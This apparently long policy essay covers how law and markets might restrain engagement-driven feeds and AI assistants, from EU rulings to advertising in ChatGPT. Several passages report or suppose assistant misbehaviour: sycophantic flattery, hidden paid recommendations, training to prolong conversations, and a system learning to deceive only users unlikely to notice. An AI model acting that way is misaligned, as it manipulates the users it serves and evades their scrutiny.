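Privacy scholars Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog want legislators to write a broader duty into statute. *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (Richards and Hartzog, 2020) proposes requiring a company to act in the best interests of the people who expose their data and online experiences to it. Courts would presume that certain practices are disloyal unless the company proved otherwise. *The Surprising Virtues of Data Loyalty* (Hartzog and Richards, 2022) adds that five activities need specific rules on top of the general duty: collection, personalization, gatekeeping, influencing and mediation. Ranking a feed involves at least personalization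 and influencing.

Aguirre, Dempsey and Surden (2020), in *AI loyalty*, apply the idea to software that acts on a person's behalf. They call a system loyal to the degree that its design minimizes conflicts of interest, makes any that remain transparent and puts the user's interests first. A buyer could therefore compare how loyal two assistants are. They consider ways to encourage loyalty that range from market pressure to strict regulation.

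### What loyalty would forbid in a feed and in an assistant

Suppose a platform tests the two reply weights from the earlier example. A weight of 10 keeps people in the app 4% longer than a weight of 2, but the share who call their time there well spent falls from 60% to 52%. Under a duty of loyalty, the company could not choose 10 to earn more advertising revenue, because it would knowingly be putting its own interests ahead of its users'. If both figures had risen, the same weight would have been lawful. The duty therefore restricts the reasons for choosing a weight, and the company's own tests become the main evidence, which gives it a reason not to ask users whether their time was well spent.

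An assistant could still carry advertisements, at least under Balkin's version. ChatGPT's labelled ads are more like a notice in a doctor's waiting room than a bribe to the doctor. An assistant would break the duty if it called an advertiser's hotel the best in town because of the payment, or if its developer had rewarded it in training for keeping people talking after they had what they came for. OpenAI would be legally bound by its promise of "answer independence" and could not quietly drop it.

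The choice of advertisement is harder to judge. If a user has told ChatGPT about their debts and then sees a clearly labelled ad for an expensive loan, nobody has deceived them, but the company has used what they said in confidence to sell them something likely to hurt them. A rule that requires companies to serve users' best interests would be easier to apply here than one that only prohibits betraying their trust.

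### Shareholders and the business model

Khan and Pozen (2019), in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, doubt that the fiduciary model fits online platforms. Many large American technology companies have incorporated in Delaware, where directors owe their loyalty to the company and its shareholders. A doctor can usually earn a living by making patients well, but a platform that sells attention can lose revenue by serving its users well. If its directors also owed loyalty to users, they would serve two groups whose interests conflict. The new duty would change little unless it put users first, which would require a different business model.

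The usual reply is that company law does not let directors break other laws for profit. Private clinics have investors too, but their doctors may not take a manufacturer's money to prescribe a useless drug. A statute that put users first would likewise settle the legal conflict. It would do less to resolve the practical conflict, because staff whose bonuses depend on revenue would still choose the weights, and outsiders would see few of those choices.

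Khan and Pozen also object that the model leaves in place the companies' market power and dependence on surveillance. They fear it encourages "an enervating complacency" that would lead people to give up on stronger regulation. Supporters answer that a duty of loyalty does not rule out competition law or a ban on some kinds of data collection. Richards and Hartzog have defended their version against charges that it would entrench surveillance capitalism and that it would end targeted advertising. A single duty is unlikely to do both, and which outcome is likelier depends on how strictly legislators define users' best interests.

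The Data Care Act, which Senator Brian Schatz introduced in 2018, would have imposed duties of care, loyalty and confidentiality on online services, but Congress has not passed it. *A Concrete Proposal for Data Loyalty* (Richards, Hartzog and Francis, 2023) draws on existing rules and bipartisan bills to make a more detailed proposal.

### What a regulator must prove under Europe's bans

Article 25 of the European Union's DSA bars online platforms from designing or running their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users or otherwise materially impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. A regulator does not have to prove that the company intended this or that anyone was harmed. The Amsterdam court applied the article to Meta's feed settings.

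The article covers less than its wording suggests. Its examples concern how a service presents choices, such as giving one option more prominence, asking again after a refusal, or making it harder to cancel than to sign up. It is unclear whether the article also covers a reply weight of 10. It does not apply to practices that the EU's older consumer and data protection laws already cover, and in *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) the DSA Observatory asks legislators to clarify the boundary between the two regimes. The article also applies only to online platforms, so ChatGPT, as a designated search engine, appears to fall outside it.

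Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, in force since February 2025, covers all AI systems, including feeds and assistants. Violations carry fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. To show a breach of the article's ban on manipulation, a regulator has to establish four elements.

| Element | Why it is hard to prove |
|---|---|
| The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | A manipulative answer can read like an ordinary recommendation |
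| Their aim or effect is to distort behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision | Persuasion changes behaviour too, so a change alone is not enough |
| People take decisions they would not otherwise have taken | This needs a comparison group, and usually only the provider can run the experiment |
| The result is significant harm, or a reasonable likelihood of it | Many losses are small, and serious harms such as depression have several causes |

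Suppose an assistant hides a payment from a hotel, and a traveller spends €30 more as a result. The technique is deceptive and changed the traveller's decision, but few people would call €30 significant harm. If a million travellers each lose €30, the hotels have gained €30 million. The article mentions harm to groups, so a regulator could argue that the losses should be added together, but the wording leaves this unclear.

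The Commission's 2025 guidelines interpret "purposefully" to include systems that pick up manipulative techniques in training, so the word does not excuse a company even if no one intended its model to flatter or pressure people. Article 5 separately bans exploiting weaknesses that arise from age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. That ban applies whatever technique is used, but it still requires material distortion and significant harm.

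### The cases against TikTok and Meta

On February 6, 2026, the Commission issued a preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design breaks the law. It relied on the DSA's duties to assess and reduce systemic risks, so it did not have to prove that a particular user was manipulated. The Commission said that rewarding people with new videos as they scroll can put them into "autopilot mode", as Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*. It also objected to autoplay and the highly personalized recommendations, according to Isola. It considered TikTok's screen-time reminders too easy to dismiss, and suggested phasing out infinite scroll, introducing effective breaks, including at night, and changing the recommender system.

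TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and promised to fight them. Stokel-Walker cites a report that TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, hoped for sales of up to $186 billion in 2025. At that level, the DSA's maximum fine of 6% of sales would be about $11 billion.

The Commission reached a similar preliminary finding about Facebook and Instagram on July 10. Meta must change key features or face a fine that could reach billions of euros, according to NL Times' *Addictive design* (2026). The November finding on TikTok's "rabbit holes" most directly concerns a feed's objective, because it covers which videos the system picks and in what order, whereas infinite scroll and autoplay affect how it delivers them. Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*, connects that finding to two Amnesty International studies of how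 the feed leads children who watch videos about mental health toward depressive and suicidal content. Dittmer welcomes the case but wants binding design rules, since a company can answer a single investigation with a quick fix.

None of these findings is final. The Commission describes the remaining steps in *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), which concerns scam advertisements. The company may examine the Commission's file and reply in writing, and the Commission consults a board of national regulators. The Commission can issue a decision and a fine only after these steps. If it does, the courts will have to decide how much a company must do to make its measures "reasonable, proportionate and effective".

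American plaintiffs have challenged product design through ordinary injury law. According to *欧盟围堵算法成瘾* (张, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report on the EU's plans, a Los Angeles court held Meta and Google liable in March 2026 for harm to a 20-year-old woman who said their products had kept her addicted since childhood. The court awarded $6 million. Such a verdict compensates one person but does not specify which design changes would prevent another lawsuit.

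### The Digital Fairness Act

On November 11, 2026, the Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, which would fill several of these gaps. It would replace the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), Article 10 repeats much of the DSA's ban on manipulative interfaces but extends it to every trader with an online interface. The extended ban would probably cover assistants sold to consumers.

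The proposal would also ban ten specific tricks outright, including fake notifications and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. A regulator would only have to show that a company used one of these tricks, without measuring its effect on anyone. The Commission could extend the list without new legislation. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome that power. They also point to a clause under which continuing to use a service counts as a "transactional decision". Consumer law protects such decisions, so a company could break the law by manipulating someone into scrolling for another hour, even if they buy nothing.

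Article 17 of the proposal, on addictive features, is milder. It would require companies to let adults switch off features that are designed to encourage compulsive use or that could reasonably be foreseen to do so (Stanciuc, 2026, *Digital Fairness Act*). Examples are autoplay, endless scrolling, rewards for daily use, and AI that simulates a relationship to keep people talking. A ranking weight does not obviously fit this list. To apply the article to a reply weight of 10, a regulator would probably have to show that the company could foresee the weight causing compulsive use.

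The Commission considered requiring companies to turn such features off by default. According to Domínguez de Olazábal, it decided against this partly because it would disrupt business models and consumers' experience. EDRi's *Breaking the Extractive Digital Business Model* (2026) had asked for that default and for a presumption that addictive design is unfair. Domínguez de Olazábal, who advises EDRi, notes that 58% of consultation respondents who supported EU action preferred to opt in. That figure is weak evidence of public opinion, since respondents chose to take part and it excludes those who opposed any action. A better argument for the default is that the Act might otherwise let a company defend a manipulative feature on the grounds that users can turn it off, unless legislators rule out that defense.

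The Commission expects the Act to save consumers €13.7 billion a year, including the value of lost time, at a continuing cost to business of about €678 million. According to 张's report, the Commission estimates that the Act will prevent €88.4 billion in financial losses between 2025 and 2035, or between €8 billion and €9 billion a year. Over a third of the annual benefit therefore seems to be the value of lost time, which is hard to estimate when people partly enjoyed that time.

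*From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) reports that the term "addictive design" had never appeared in the operative provisions of an EU legislative text before the proposed Digital Fairness Act and the KIDS Act, a separate bill on children that the Commission proposed this autumn. Neither is law yet. The European Parliament and the member states had taken no position on the Digital Fairness Act when the Commission published it. Companies would have 12 months to comply once it entered into force, and the Commission itself could fine them up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

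### A duty to measure what users value

Under a duty of loyalty, a company can avoid incriminating evidence by not collecting it. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's model law for feeds addresses this weakness. It would require a platform to measure long-term user value, meaning outcomes that people would endorse on reflection rather than what they click in the moment. The platform would also have to test how its product affects this value and publish the results.

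In this test, the platform randomly selects a held-out group of users who, for a long period such as a year, don't receive the changes it makes to increase engagement. It then compares this group with all other users. This can reveal effects that ordinary A/B tests miss, because those tests usually examine one change at a time over a few weeks.

For example, suppose a platform makes 20 changes in a year, and each raises time spent by 0.5% and lowers the share of users who call their time well spent by 0.3 percentage points. With 10,000 people surveyed in each group, chance can easily produce a difference of 1.4 points, so no single test would reveal the harm. By the end of the year, users outside the held-out group spend about 10% more time in the app than users in it (1.005²⁰ ≈ 1.105), and the share who call that time well spent is 6 points lower, which is far too large a difference to be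 chance.

The comparison can still understate the damage. If the changes lead authors to write angrier posts, the held-out users see those posts too, and satisfaction falls in both groups. A platform that writes its own survey can also word it to get favorable answers, so outsiders need to approve the wording and an auditor needs to check the figures.

The model law would also require minors' feeds to be optimized for long-term value instead of engagement by default. This spares minors from having to choose the setting themselves, which they are the least able to do. Platforms would need to know which users are minors, which usually means checking or estimating their ages.

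### Rules for chatbots

The first American laws on companion chatbots mostly regulate what a chatbot must disclose and how it handles a crisis. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers chatbots that can meet a person's social needs. Operators must make clear that the chatbot is not human when a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. If they know a user is a minor, they must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

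An earlier draft of SB 243 would have required operators to take reasonable steps to keep their chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals, the technique that makes slot machines compelling, and from encouraging people to use them more. Legislators removed that requirement before the vote. A company can therefore comply with SB 243 while training its model to make conversations last as long as possible, provided that it interrupts minors every three hours.

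Another California bill, AB 1064, did target objectives. It would have prohibited offering children a companion chatbot that could foreseeably prioritize validating a child's beliefs over facts or safety, or engagement over its own safeguards. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025, saying it could lead to a total ban on chatbots for minors. His concern was reasonable, because no developer can guarantee that a language model will never flatter a child.

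Draft rules published by China's internet regulator in December 2025 prohibit providers from making dependence, psychological control or the replacement of human contact a design goal. A ban on a goal covers techniques nobody has thought of yet, but someone has to prove the goal. The best evidence is probably the developer's choice of training rewards, which only people with access to the company's records can see. HB 2225, a bill that legislators in Washington State took up in 2026, avoids this problem by naming behaviours. For minors, it targets techniques that prolong an emotional relationship, such as excessive praise meant to foster attachment. Testers can look for these techniques in transcripts without knowing what the developer intended.

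### Free speech

In the United States, a law about what a feed promotes may restrict the platform's own speech. The Supreme Court said in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that a platform engages in expression when it selects and orders posts according to its own standards. Rules on data face a similar obstacle. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Court struck down a state law that restricted the use of prescription records for marketing but allowed other uses. Wetmachine's *Information Fiduciaries* gives that case as one reason for Balkin's proposal.

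Balkin (2015), in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment*, answers that the law has long regulated what professionals do with information about their clients. A lawyer who sells a client's secrets cannot use freedom of speech as a defense. Balkin argues that treating online companies as fiduciaries would let legislators protect users in the same way. His argument is stronger for the use of private data than for the ranking of public posts, which looks more like a newspaper editor's work than a lawyer's.

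*Moody* left a second opening for regulation, because the Court did not decide how to treat feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. In September 2025 a federal appeals court largely refused to block a California law that restricts personalized feeds for minors. Legislators who want a rule to survive in court should also avoid singling out a kind of content, as an order to demote angry posts would. They should prefer a rule that applies regardless of content, such as a ban on using predicted replies to rank posts without the user's consent, even though it targets the harm less precisely.

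### Vague terms and official judgement

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, calls addictive design a "made-up category". ITIF (2026) argues that social media addiction is not a recognized disorder, that the Commission cited no clinical evidence that the listed features cause it, and that "compulsive" or "excessive" could equally describe reading books or watching television.

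The complaint about evidence matters less than it seems, because a consumer law does not have to diagnose anyone. A regulator could use a randomized experiment to test whether autoplay makes people stay longer than they say they want to. But the complaint about vagueness has merit, because the experiment would not show how much longer is excessive. Hartzog and Richards answer the same complaint about loyalty duties by combining a flexible general duty with specific rules. In *Legislating Data Loyalty* (2022), they add that the law has applied other duties of loyalty for hundreds of years. The ten banned tricks in the Digital Fairness Act follow a similar pattern and are much clearer than Article 17.

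Industry groups prefer guidance and better enforcement to a new act, as DIGITALEUROPE (2025) argued before the proposal. Apple, Google and TikTok told the Commission that existing law covers the harms, according to EPC's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*. Domínguez de Olazábal agrees that it often does, but says these practices spread anyway because regulators had to prove unfairness through a complex assessment each time. The DSA Observatory's article proposes reversing the burden of proof, so that a company would have to show that its design does not exploit people. This would help where elements of manipulation are hard to prove from outside, but it could penalize a small firm that cannot afford the experiments needed to show this.

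ITIF also accuses EU officials of "cosplaying product managers". The accusation reflects a serious worry that a government which decides what a feed may aim for will end up deciding what people should want. China's requirement that recommender systems promote "mainstream values" is an example. Some rules carry much more of this risk than others. A ban on hiding a hotel's payment leaves the traveller free to choose any hotel. The Knight-Georgetown model law makes users' own considered judgement the standard, although somebody still has to decide how to measure it. Reducing a run of sad videos requires someone to decide which videos are sad and how many are too many, and a grieving person may disagree with those decisions.

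## The view that informed users and competition will discipline providers

Supporters of the market would let the grieving person decide how many sad videos to see. Users who find that a feed shows too many or too few can switch to another, so no official has to work out the right number. Supporters expect providers that mistreat users to lose them and the income they bring. OpenAI (2025) relies on this reasoning in its Model Spec. It gives businesses wide freedom to restrict the assistants they build on its models because it expects those that restrict them too much to be "less competitive in an open market".

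Users can more credibly threaten to leave an assistant than a social network, because switching assistants doesn't separate them from their friends. A traveller can ask two assistants the same question about hotels within a minute and keep using the one that answers better. Saved memories and connected accounts make switching harder, but competitors have a reason to make it easier. In 2026, Anthropic introduced a tool that imports a user's saved memories from another assistant.

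Supporters also argue that laws freeze designs that are still improving. The EU adopted the Digital Services Act shortly before ChatGPT appeared, which helps explain why assistants now have to fit rules written for search engines. If legislators had specified in 2022 how users must be able to correct a feed, they would probably have required buttons, and written requests have since proved more expressive. Companies can also act faster than regulators. OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update within days of users' complaints, while the European Commission took about two years to reach a preliminary finding on TikTok's addictive design. However, users could see the flattery, and providers face no such pressure to fix faults that nobody notices.

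### How many users have to leave

A small model shows when the threat works. The numbers are invented for illustration. A provider earns r per user from an honest design and r + m from a manipulative one. A share s of users is informed, meaning that they would recognize the manipulation, and a share q of those people leave because of it. Nobody else leaves. For every user it started with, the provider then earns (1 − s·q)(r + m) from the manipulative design. This exceeds r only if

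s·q < m / (r + m)

If r is 10 and m is 2, the threshold is 2/12, or about 17% of all users.

| Informed users | Share of them who leave | Users lost | Income per original user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | 18% | 9.84 |
| 40% | 25% | 10% | 10.80 |
| 40% | 50% | 20% | 9.60 |

The honest design earns 10. In the first row, one user in five is informed, and enough of them would leave a manipulative design that the honest one earns more. The other four in five also get the honest design, although they would not have noticed the manipulation. The legal scholar Alan Schwartz and the economist Louis Wilde made a similar argument about consumer contracts in 1979, that if enough buyers compare terms, sellers who compete for them may offer good terms to everyone. In the second row, twice as many users are informed, but three-quarters of them stay, so manipulation earns more. Informing users therefore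 achieves little if they have no better alternative. If every rival uses the same design, q is close to zero however much users know.

The threshold also rises with the profit from manipulation. If m is 10, half of all users would have to leave. So the market is best at preventing manipulation that earns little, unless the more profitable kinds are easier to spot.

The model assumes that everyone gets the same design, which fits a printed contract better than a personalized service. Suppose the provider can recognize the informed 20% and treats only them honestly. It then earns 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 12 = 11.6 per user and loses nobody, so the informed minority no longer protects anyone else. Nobody at the company has to plan this, because a system trained to keep each user coming back could learn to avoid dishonesty only with users who react badly to it.

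### What providers tell users

Supporters can point to the growing amount of information about assistants. OpenAI's Model Spec contains some of the most specific promises. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI bars its models from pursuing goals of their own, including "revenue or upsell for OpenAI or other large language model providers". In one example, a user is short of money and curious about upgrading from the free plan. The model should compare the plans and explain that the free one may be enough.

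OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes this rule as a commitment to optimize answers for users' benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". The word "non-beneficial" leaves OpenAI to decide which time on the site benefits users. The company also promises never to intentionally compromise the model's objectivity through its hidden instructions in ChatGPT.

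These promises have gaps. The promise about hidden instructions covers only OpenAI's own products. OpenAI encourages businesses that build on its models to follow the same principles but does not require it, reasoning that people can always use ChatGPT instead. The ban on seeking revenue covers only revenue for companies that provide language models, so a hotel chain can tell its assistant to sell the chain's rooms. The Spec also governs the model rather than the whole product, so it does not cover the separate system that picks advertisements.

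OpenAI published the current version of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents five values that now organize the text. One is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the old and new texts and reports in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) that the "red lines" have not changed and include a pledge not to let anyone use the models for large-scale manipulation or to undermine human autonomy.

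Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they give little guidance on difficult cases. Such examples also give little help to someone choosing between assistants, since any provider would promise not to push a poor user into an upgrade. An example would be more useful if the honest answer cost the provider money and a slanted one were hard to detect.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which the company rewrote in January 2026, describes a character more than a set of rules. Anthropic asks Claude not to influence people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or bypassing their reason. It adds that if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, something has probably gone wrong, which is close to the disclosure test for manipulation. Anthropic wants Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, so that people return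 because it does them good and not out of compulsion. Claude should also have no hidden agenda and should give Anthropic's interests no special weight when it advises people. The two companies promise much the same thing about their own interests.

Some providers also release the instructions that open every conversation. Anthropic has published them for its own Claude apps since 2024. xAI began publishing Grok's in May 2025, after an unauthorized change made Grok bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. When Grok praised Hitler that July, outsiders could find a recently added instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, which xAI then deleted. But that same month, users noticed that Grok 4 sometimes looked up Elon Musk's posts before answering contested questions, and no published instruction told it to. Businesses that build products on these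 models rarely publish their own instructions.

In 2023 Meta published 22 "system cards" about the ranking systems on Facebook and Instagram. Each card lists some of the signals and predictions behind a ranking and the settings that affect it, but not the weights. A reader can learn that a feed predicts replies, but not how much weight the ranking gives them. The cards also contain no promise about manipulation that Meta could break.

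### Advertising in assistants

Advertising in ChatGPT tested whether providers would compete over such promises. OpenAI announced its advertising principles in January 2026, before the first ads appeared. It promised to keep answers independent of ads, not to optimize for time spent in ChatGPT, to keep conversations private from advertisers, and always to offer a paid tier without ads. It also said it would not show ads to users it believed to be under 18, or next to sensitive subjects such as health and politics.

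Anthropic replied in February that Claude would stay free of ads. It argued that even ads kept apart from the answers would give a company a reason to make people use the product more. It did not rule out changing this policy, but promised to explain any change openly. Its Super Bowl commercials showed a chatbot interrupting personal advice to pitch a product. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called them dishonest, and they did depict what OpenAI had promised not to do. Altman also said that Anthropic sold an expensive product to rich people, while OpenAI wanted to reach billions who could not pay.

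Other rivals also saw an advantage in avoiding ads. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January that Google had no plans for ads in its Gemini app, though Google already sold them in its AI search results. Perplexity, which had experimented with ads since 2024, was phasing them out because it feared that users would stop trusting its answers.

This is how supporters expect competition to work. Anthropic paid to tell ChatGPT's users about a possible conflict of interest, which could raise s, and offered them an alternative, which could raise q. A competitor has a stronger reason than any regulator to do this, but it also has a reason to exaggerate.

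OpenAI's advertising business has grown quickly since then. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, by October 21 ads were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reports 83 countries, up from 63 in September, and 20,000 advertisers in late August.

OpenAI is also testing ads that appear while ChatGPT processes a request, according to Schoon (2026), in *ChatGPT is adding new ads*. An illustration in OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) shows a grocery ad while the user waits for an image. The user would have been waiting anyway, but OpenAI can now earn money from the wait, which weakens its reason to shorten it. In the same announcement, OpenAI offers advertisers better tools for measuring what their ads achieve. Those tools will also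 make it easier to see which changes to ChatGPT raise advertising income.

OpenAI explained in October how it chooses ads in ChatGPT. It turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings to find possible matches, and also uses a specially trained language model to select candidates based on the chat, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026). Osmundson (2026) reports in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* that an auction then helps decide which ads appear. The ad system runs separately from the system that writes the reply, so a failure in the ad service does not delay the answer. This separation makes an ad less likely to enter an answer as ChatGPT writes it, but it would not prevent advertising income from influencing how OpenAI trains the next model.

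Zoë Hitzig, an economist who resigned as an OpenAI researcher in February, expected the first ads to follow the principles. She worried about later ones, because a company that depends on advertising has a growing reason to override its own rules. The record so far is consistent with her view but doesn't confirm it. In October, OpenAI was still describing ads and answers as separate, while finding more places to put ads.

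### Subscriptions against advertising

Supporters of the market often prefer subscriptions, because the provider then depends on renewals. A subscriber's threat to leave is also much stronger, because it puts more revenue at risk. A subscriber at $20 a month pays $240 a year, while OpenAI's advertising income of $1 billion a year comes to roughly $1 for each of the more than a billion weekly users it reported at the end of August. The advertising figure is higher per person who sees ads, since many users pay for an ad-free tier or live in countries that had no ads yet.

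Suppose a manipulative change would earn an extra $1 per user per year. If r is 1, the change raises revenue as long as fewer than half of the users leave. If r is 240, it raises revenue only if fewer than 1 in 241 leave, or about 0.4%. These figures leave out costs. Losing a subscriber whose heavy use costs more than the fee would not hurt the provider, while a free user who might subscribe later is worth more than $1. Even so, the difference between the two thresholds is large enough to support the argument.

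OpenAI defends advertising on the grounds that it keeps ChatGPT available to people who can't or won't pay. That is a real benefit, because subscriptions alone would exclude many of them. But offering both a free tier with ads and a paid tier without them can weaken market discipline. If the people who know most about manipulation are also the most likely to pay, they move to the paid tier, and fewer of those who remain would leave over the design of the ads. Subscribers can protect free users only from problems in the parts of the product that both groups use. If OpenAI trained its models to steer people subtly, subscribers using the same models might notice, but they wouldn't notice manipulative ads, which they never see.

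### When the law holds a provider to its promises

Published promises can bind a company even without a law specific to AI. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against statements that are likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their choices, and it does not have to prove that the company intended to mislead. Twitter asked users for phone numbers and email addresses to secure their accounts but also used them to target ads, and in 2022 it agreed to pay a $150 million penalty. The FTC could seek that penalty because Twitter was already under an order from an earlier case. A company's first broken promise usually leads to an order, and fines follow only if it breaks the order.

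This law is well suited to promises like OpenAI's statement that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers. The statement is a factual claim about how the product works now, and it matters to anyone asking ChatGPT to recommend a hotel. If OpenAI's records showed that advertisers' payments affected the answers, the FTC would have a strong case.

The Model Spec is harder to enforce because OpenAI calls it a target, and "not a claim that our models already behave this way perfectly today". *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a test suite the company has released to measure how well its models follow the Spec. If a user finds ChatGPT pushing an upgrade, which departs from the Spec, OpenAI can answer that it warned this could happen. The commitment not to optimize for revenue is firmer because it concerns what the company intends, so that warning would be a poor defence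 if OpenAI knowingly rewarded answers that sold subscriptions.

European law makes a similar distinction for codes of conduct. Under the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices, a company that says it is bound by a code can mislead consumers by breaking it, but only if the commitment is firm and verifiable rather than aspirational. A company's own specification may not count as a code, though a false claim about a product can still be misleading. Individual users can sue under many American state laws, but they often have to show that they relied on the company's promise, and few people read a specification before opening an app.

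A company can also change its promises. OpenAI revised the Spec on August 18, 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes*, and again ten weeks later. If it clearly announced that advertisers could pay for a place in ChatGPT's answers, and labelled those places, there would be little basis for a deception claim. Users would then have to decide whether to leave. There is even less basis for a claim against a provider that promises nothing, so a cautious company may prefer vague statements to specific ones. But competition can encourage specific promises, as it did when Anthropic made a public promise about ads to win customers.

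## Whether the controls work and whether people use them

A provider that labels a button "Not interested" promises users that the button works. Outsiders can test whether it does, and they can also ask how many people press it. These questions are connected because people have little reason to use a control that does nothing, and if nobody uses it, the provider has little reason to improve it.

### YouTube's buttons

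*Does This Button Work?* (Ricks and McCrosky, 2022) reports an experiment by Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, with 22,722 volunteers. The volunteers installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube videos. The researchers randomly assigned them to five groups. In four groups, pressing the button sent YouTube one of its own signals, such as "Dislike" or "Not interested". In the fifth, it sent nothing, which showed how often unwanted videos would have returned without a signal.

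The researchers paired each rejected video with the videos YouTube later recommended to the same person. Research assistants compared about 40,000 pairs and counted a recommendation as bad if it was too similar to the rejected video. Mozilla reported how many bad recommendations each signal prevented.

| Signal sent to YouTube | Bad recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% |
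| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| Not interested | 11% |

Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate* estimates that bad recommendations made up about 2.3% of all recommendations in the group that sent no feedback. If the 43% reduction held across the whole site, the best button would have cut that share to about 1.3%. Both shares are small, but some of the rejected videos showed war footage or gruesome horror scenes, and a person may mind every one.

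"Don't recommend channel" has a narrower purpose, so its effect is easier to check. Videos from the rejected channel made up about 0.4% of later recommendations when the extension sent nothing and about 0.1% when it sent this signal, so the button mostly worked, though not always. In a reply reported by 9to5Google, YouTube said its controls deliberately "do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints", because doing so could create echo chambers. That is a fair objection to judging "Not interested" by whether a topic disappears, but it also means that people who wanted a topic to disappear had no button for it.

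*How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (Liu, Wu and Resnick, 2024) used automated sock-puppet accounts instead of volunteers and found a different ranking of the buttons. In August 2022, 139 accounts each watched 40 videos on one topic, such as the American political right or criticism of religion. Each account then tried one way of getting rid of the topic, up to 40 times. Pressing "Not interested" removed 88% of the topic's recommendations from the homepage on average. Deleting videos from the watch history removed 77%, and "Don't recommend channel" removed 49%. The rejected channels almost vanished, but others on the same topic took their place.

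The behaviour of Liu and colleagues' accounts probably explains much of the disagreement about "Not interested". These accounts pressed the button repeatedly on a single topic and never chose to watch it in between. Mozilla's volunteers rejected whatever annoyed them and otherwise watched what they liked, possibly including similar videos. Mozilla's figures are therefore closer to what ordinary users got, while Liu and colleagues' figures show what a patient and consistent user could achieve. Liu and colleagues' figures are also less precise, because they are based on only 50 homepage recommendations for each combination of topic and method.

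None of the methods significantly changed the recommendations beside a video that was playing. This was a hard test, because the accounts always opened a video on the unwanted topic, which is a reasonable sign that a viewer wants more. Mozilla also found that the buttons had less effect on these recommendations than on those on the homepage.

### "Not interested" on TikTok

*When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026) covers TikTok's phone app, whereas earlier audits mostly covered the website. The researchers copied an account's viewing history to new accounts by replaying the data that the app sends to TikTok's servers. They then made the matching accounts behave differently and compared their feeds. They ran the experiment five times each for cooking, fitness and sports betting, in three phases of 200 videos.

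In the first phase, an account searched for its topic, watched 25 of the results and then scrolled through the main feed, watching everything on the topic and skipping the rest. Cooking and betting each made up 44.5% of the feed for their accounts, and fitness made up 38%. For accounts that skipped everything, 8.5% of the feed was cooking, 1.5% was betting and 1.5% was fitness.

In the second phase, copies of these accounts tried to get rid of the topic. Some skipped its videos within two seconds, while others watched them and then pressed "Not interested". A preliminary test on cooking compared both groups with accounts that kept watching.

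| What the account did with cooking videos | Cooking videos in its feed |
|---|---|
| Kept watching them | 30.5% |
| Skipped them | 16% |
| Watched them, then pressed "Not interested" | 4.75% |

The lowest figure was statistically indistinguishable from that of an account with no personalization. The button worked even though the accounts had watched the videos first, which would normally suggest interest. In ten of the 15 full runs, it reduced the topic significantly more than skipping did, and it made no clear difference in the other five. But users may struggle to find it because they have to hold a finger on the video or open the "Share" menu.

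In the third phase, some accounts kept objecting while others started watching the topic again. Kaplan and colleagues counted a "relapse" if an account that had started watching again saw significantly more of the topic than its counterpart that kept objecting.

| Topic | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not interested" |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
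| Sports betting | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

Northeastern Global News' *Is TikTok listening to your 'Not Interested' requests?*, an article from the researchers' university, says that unwanted topics may return "within minutes" after users stop pressing the button. The paper gives no time. It compares totals over 200 videos, which a person could scroll through in one sitting. More importantly, the accounts had stopped pressing the button and gone back to watching the topic, so the experiment cannot show what happens to someone who presses the button for a while and then neither presses it nor watches the topic.

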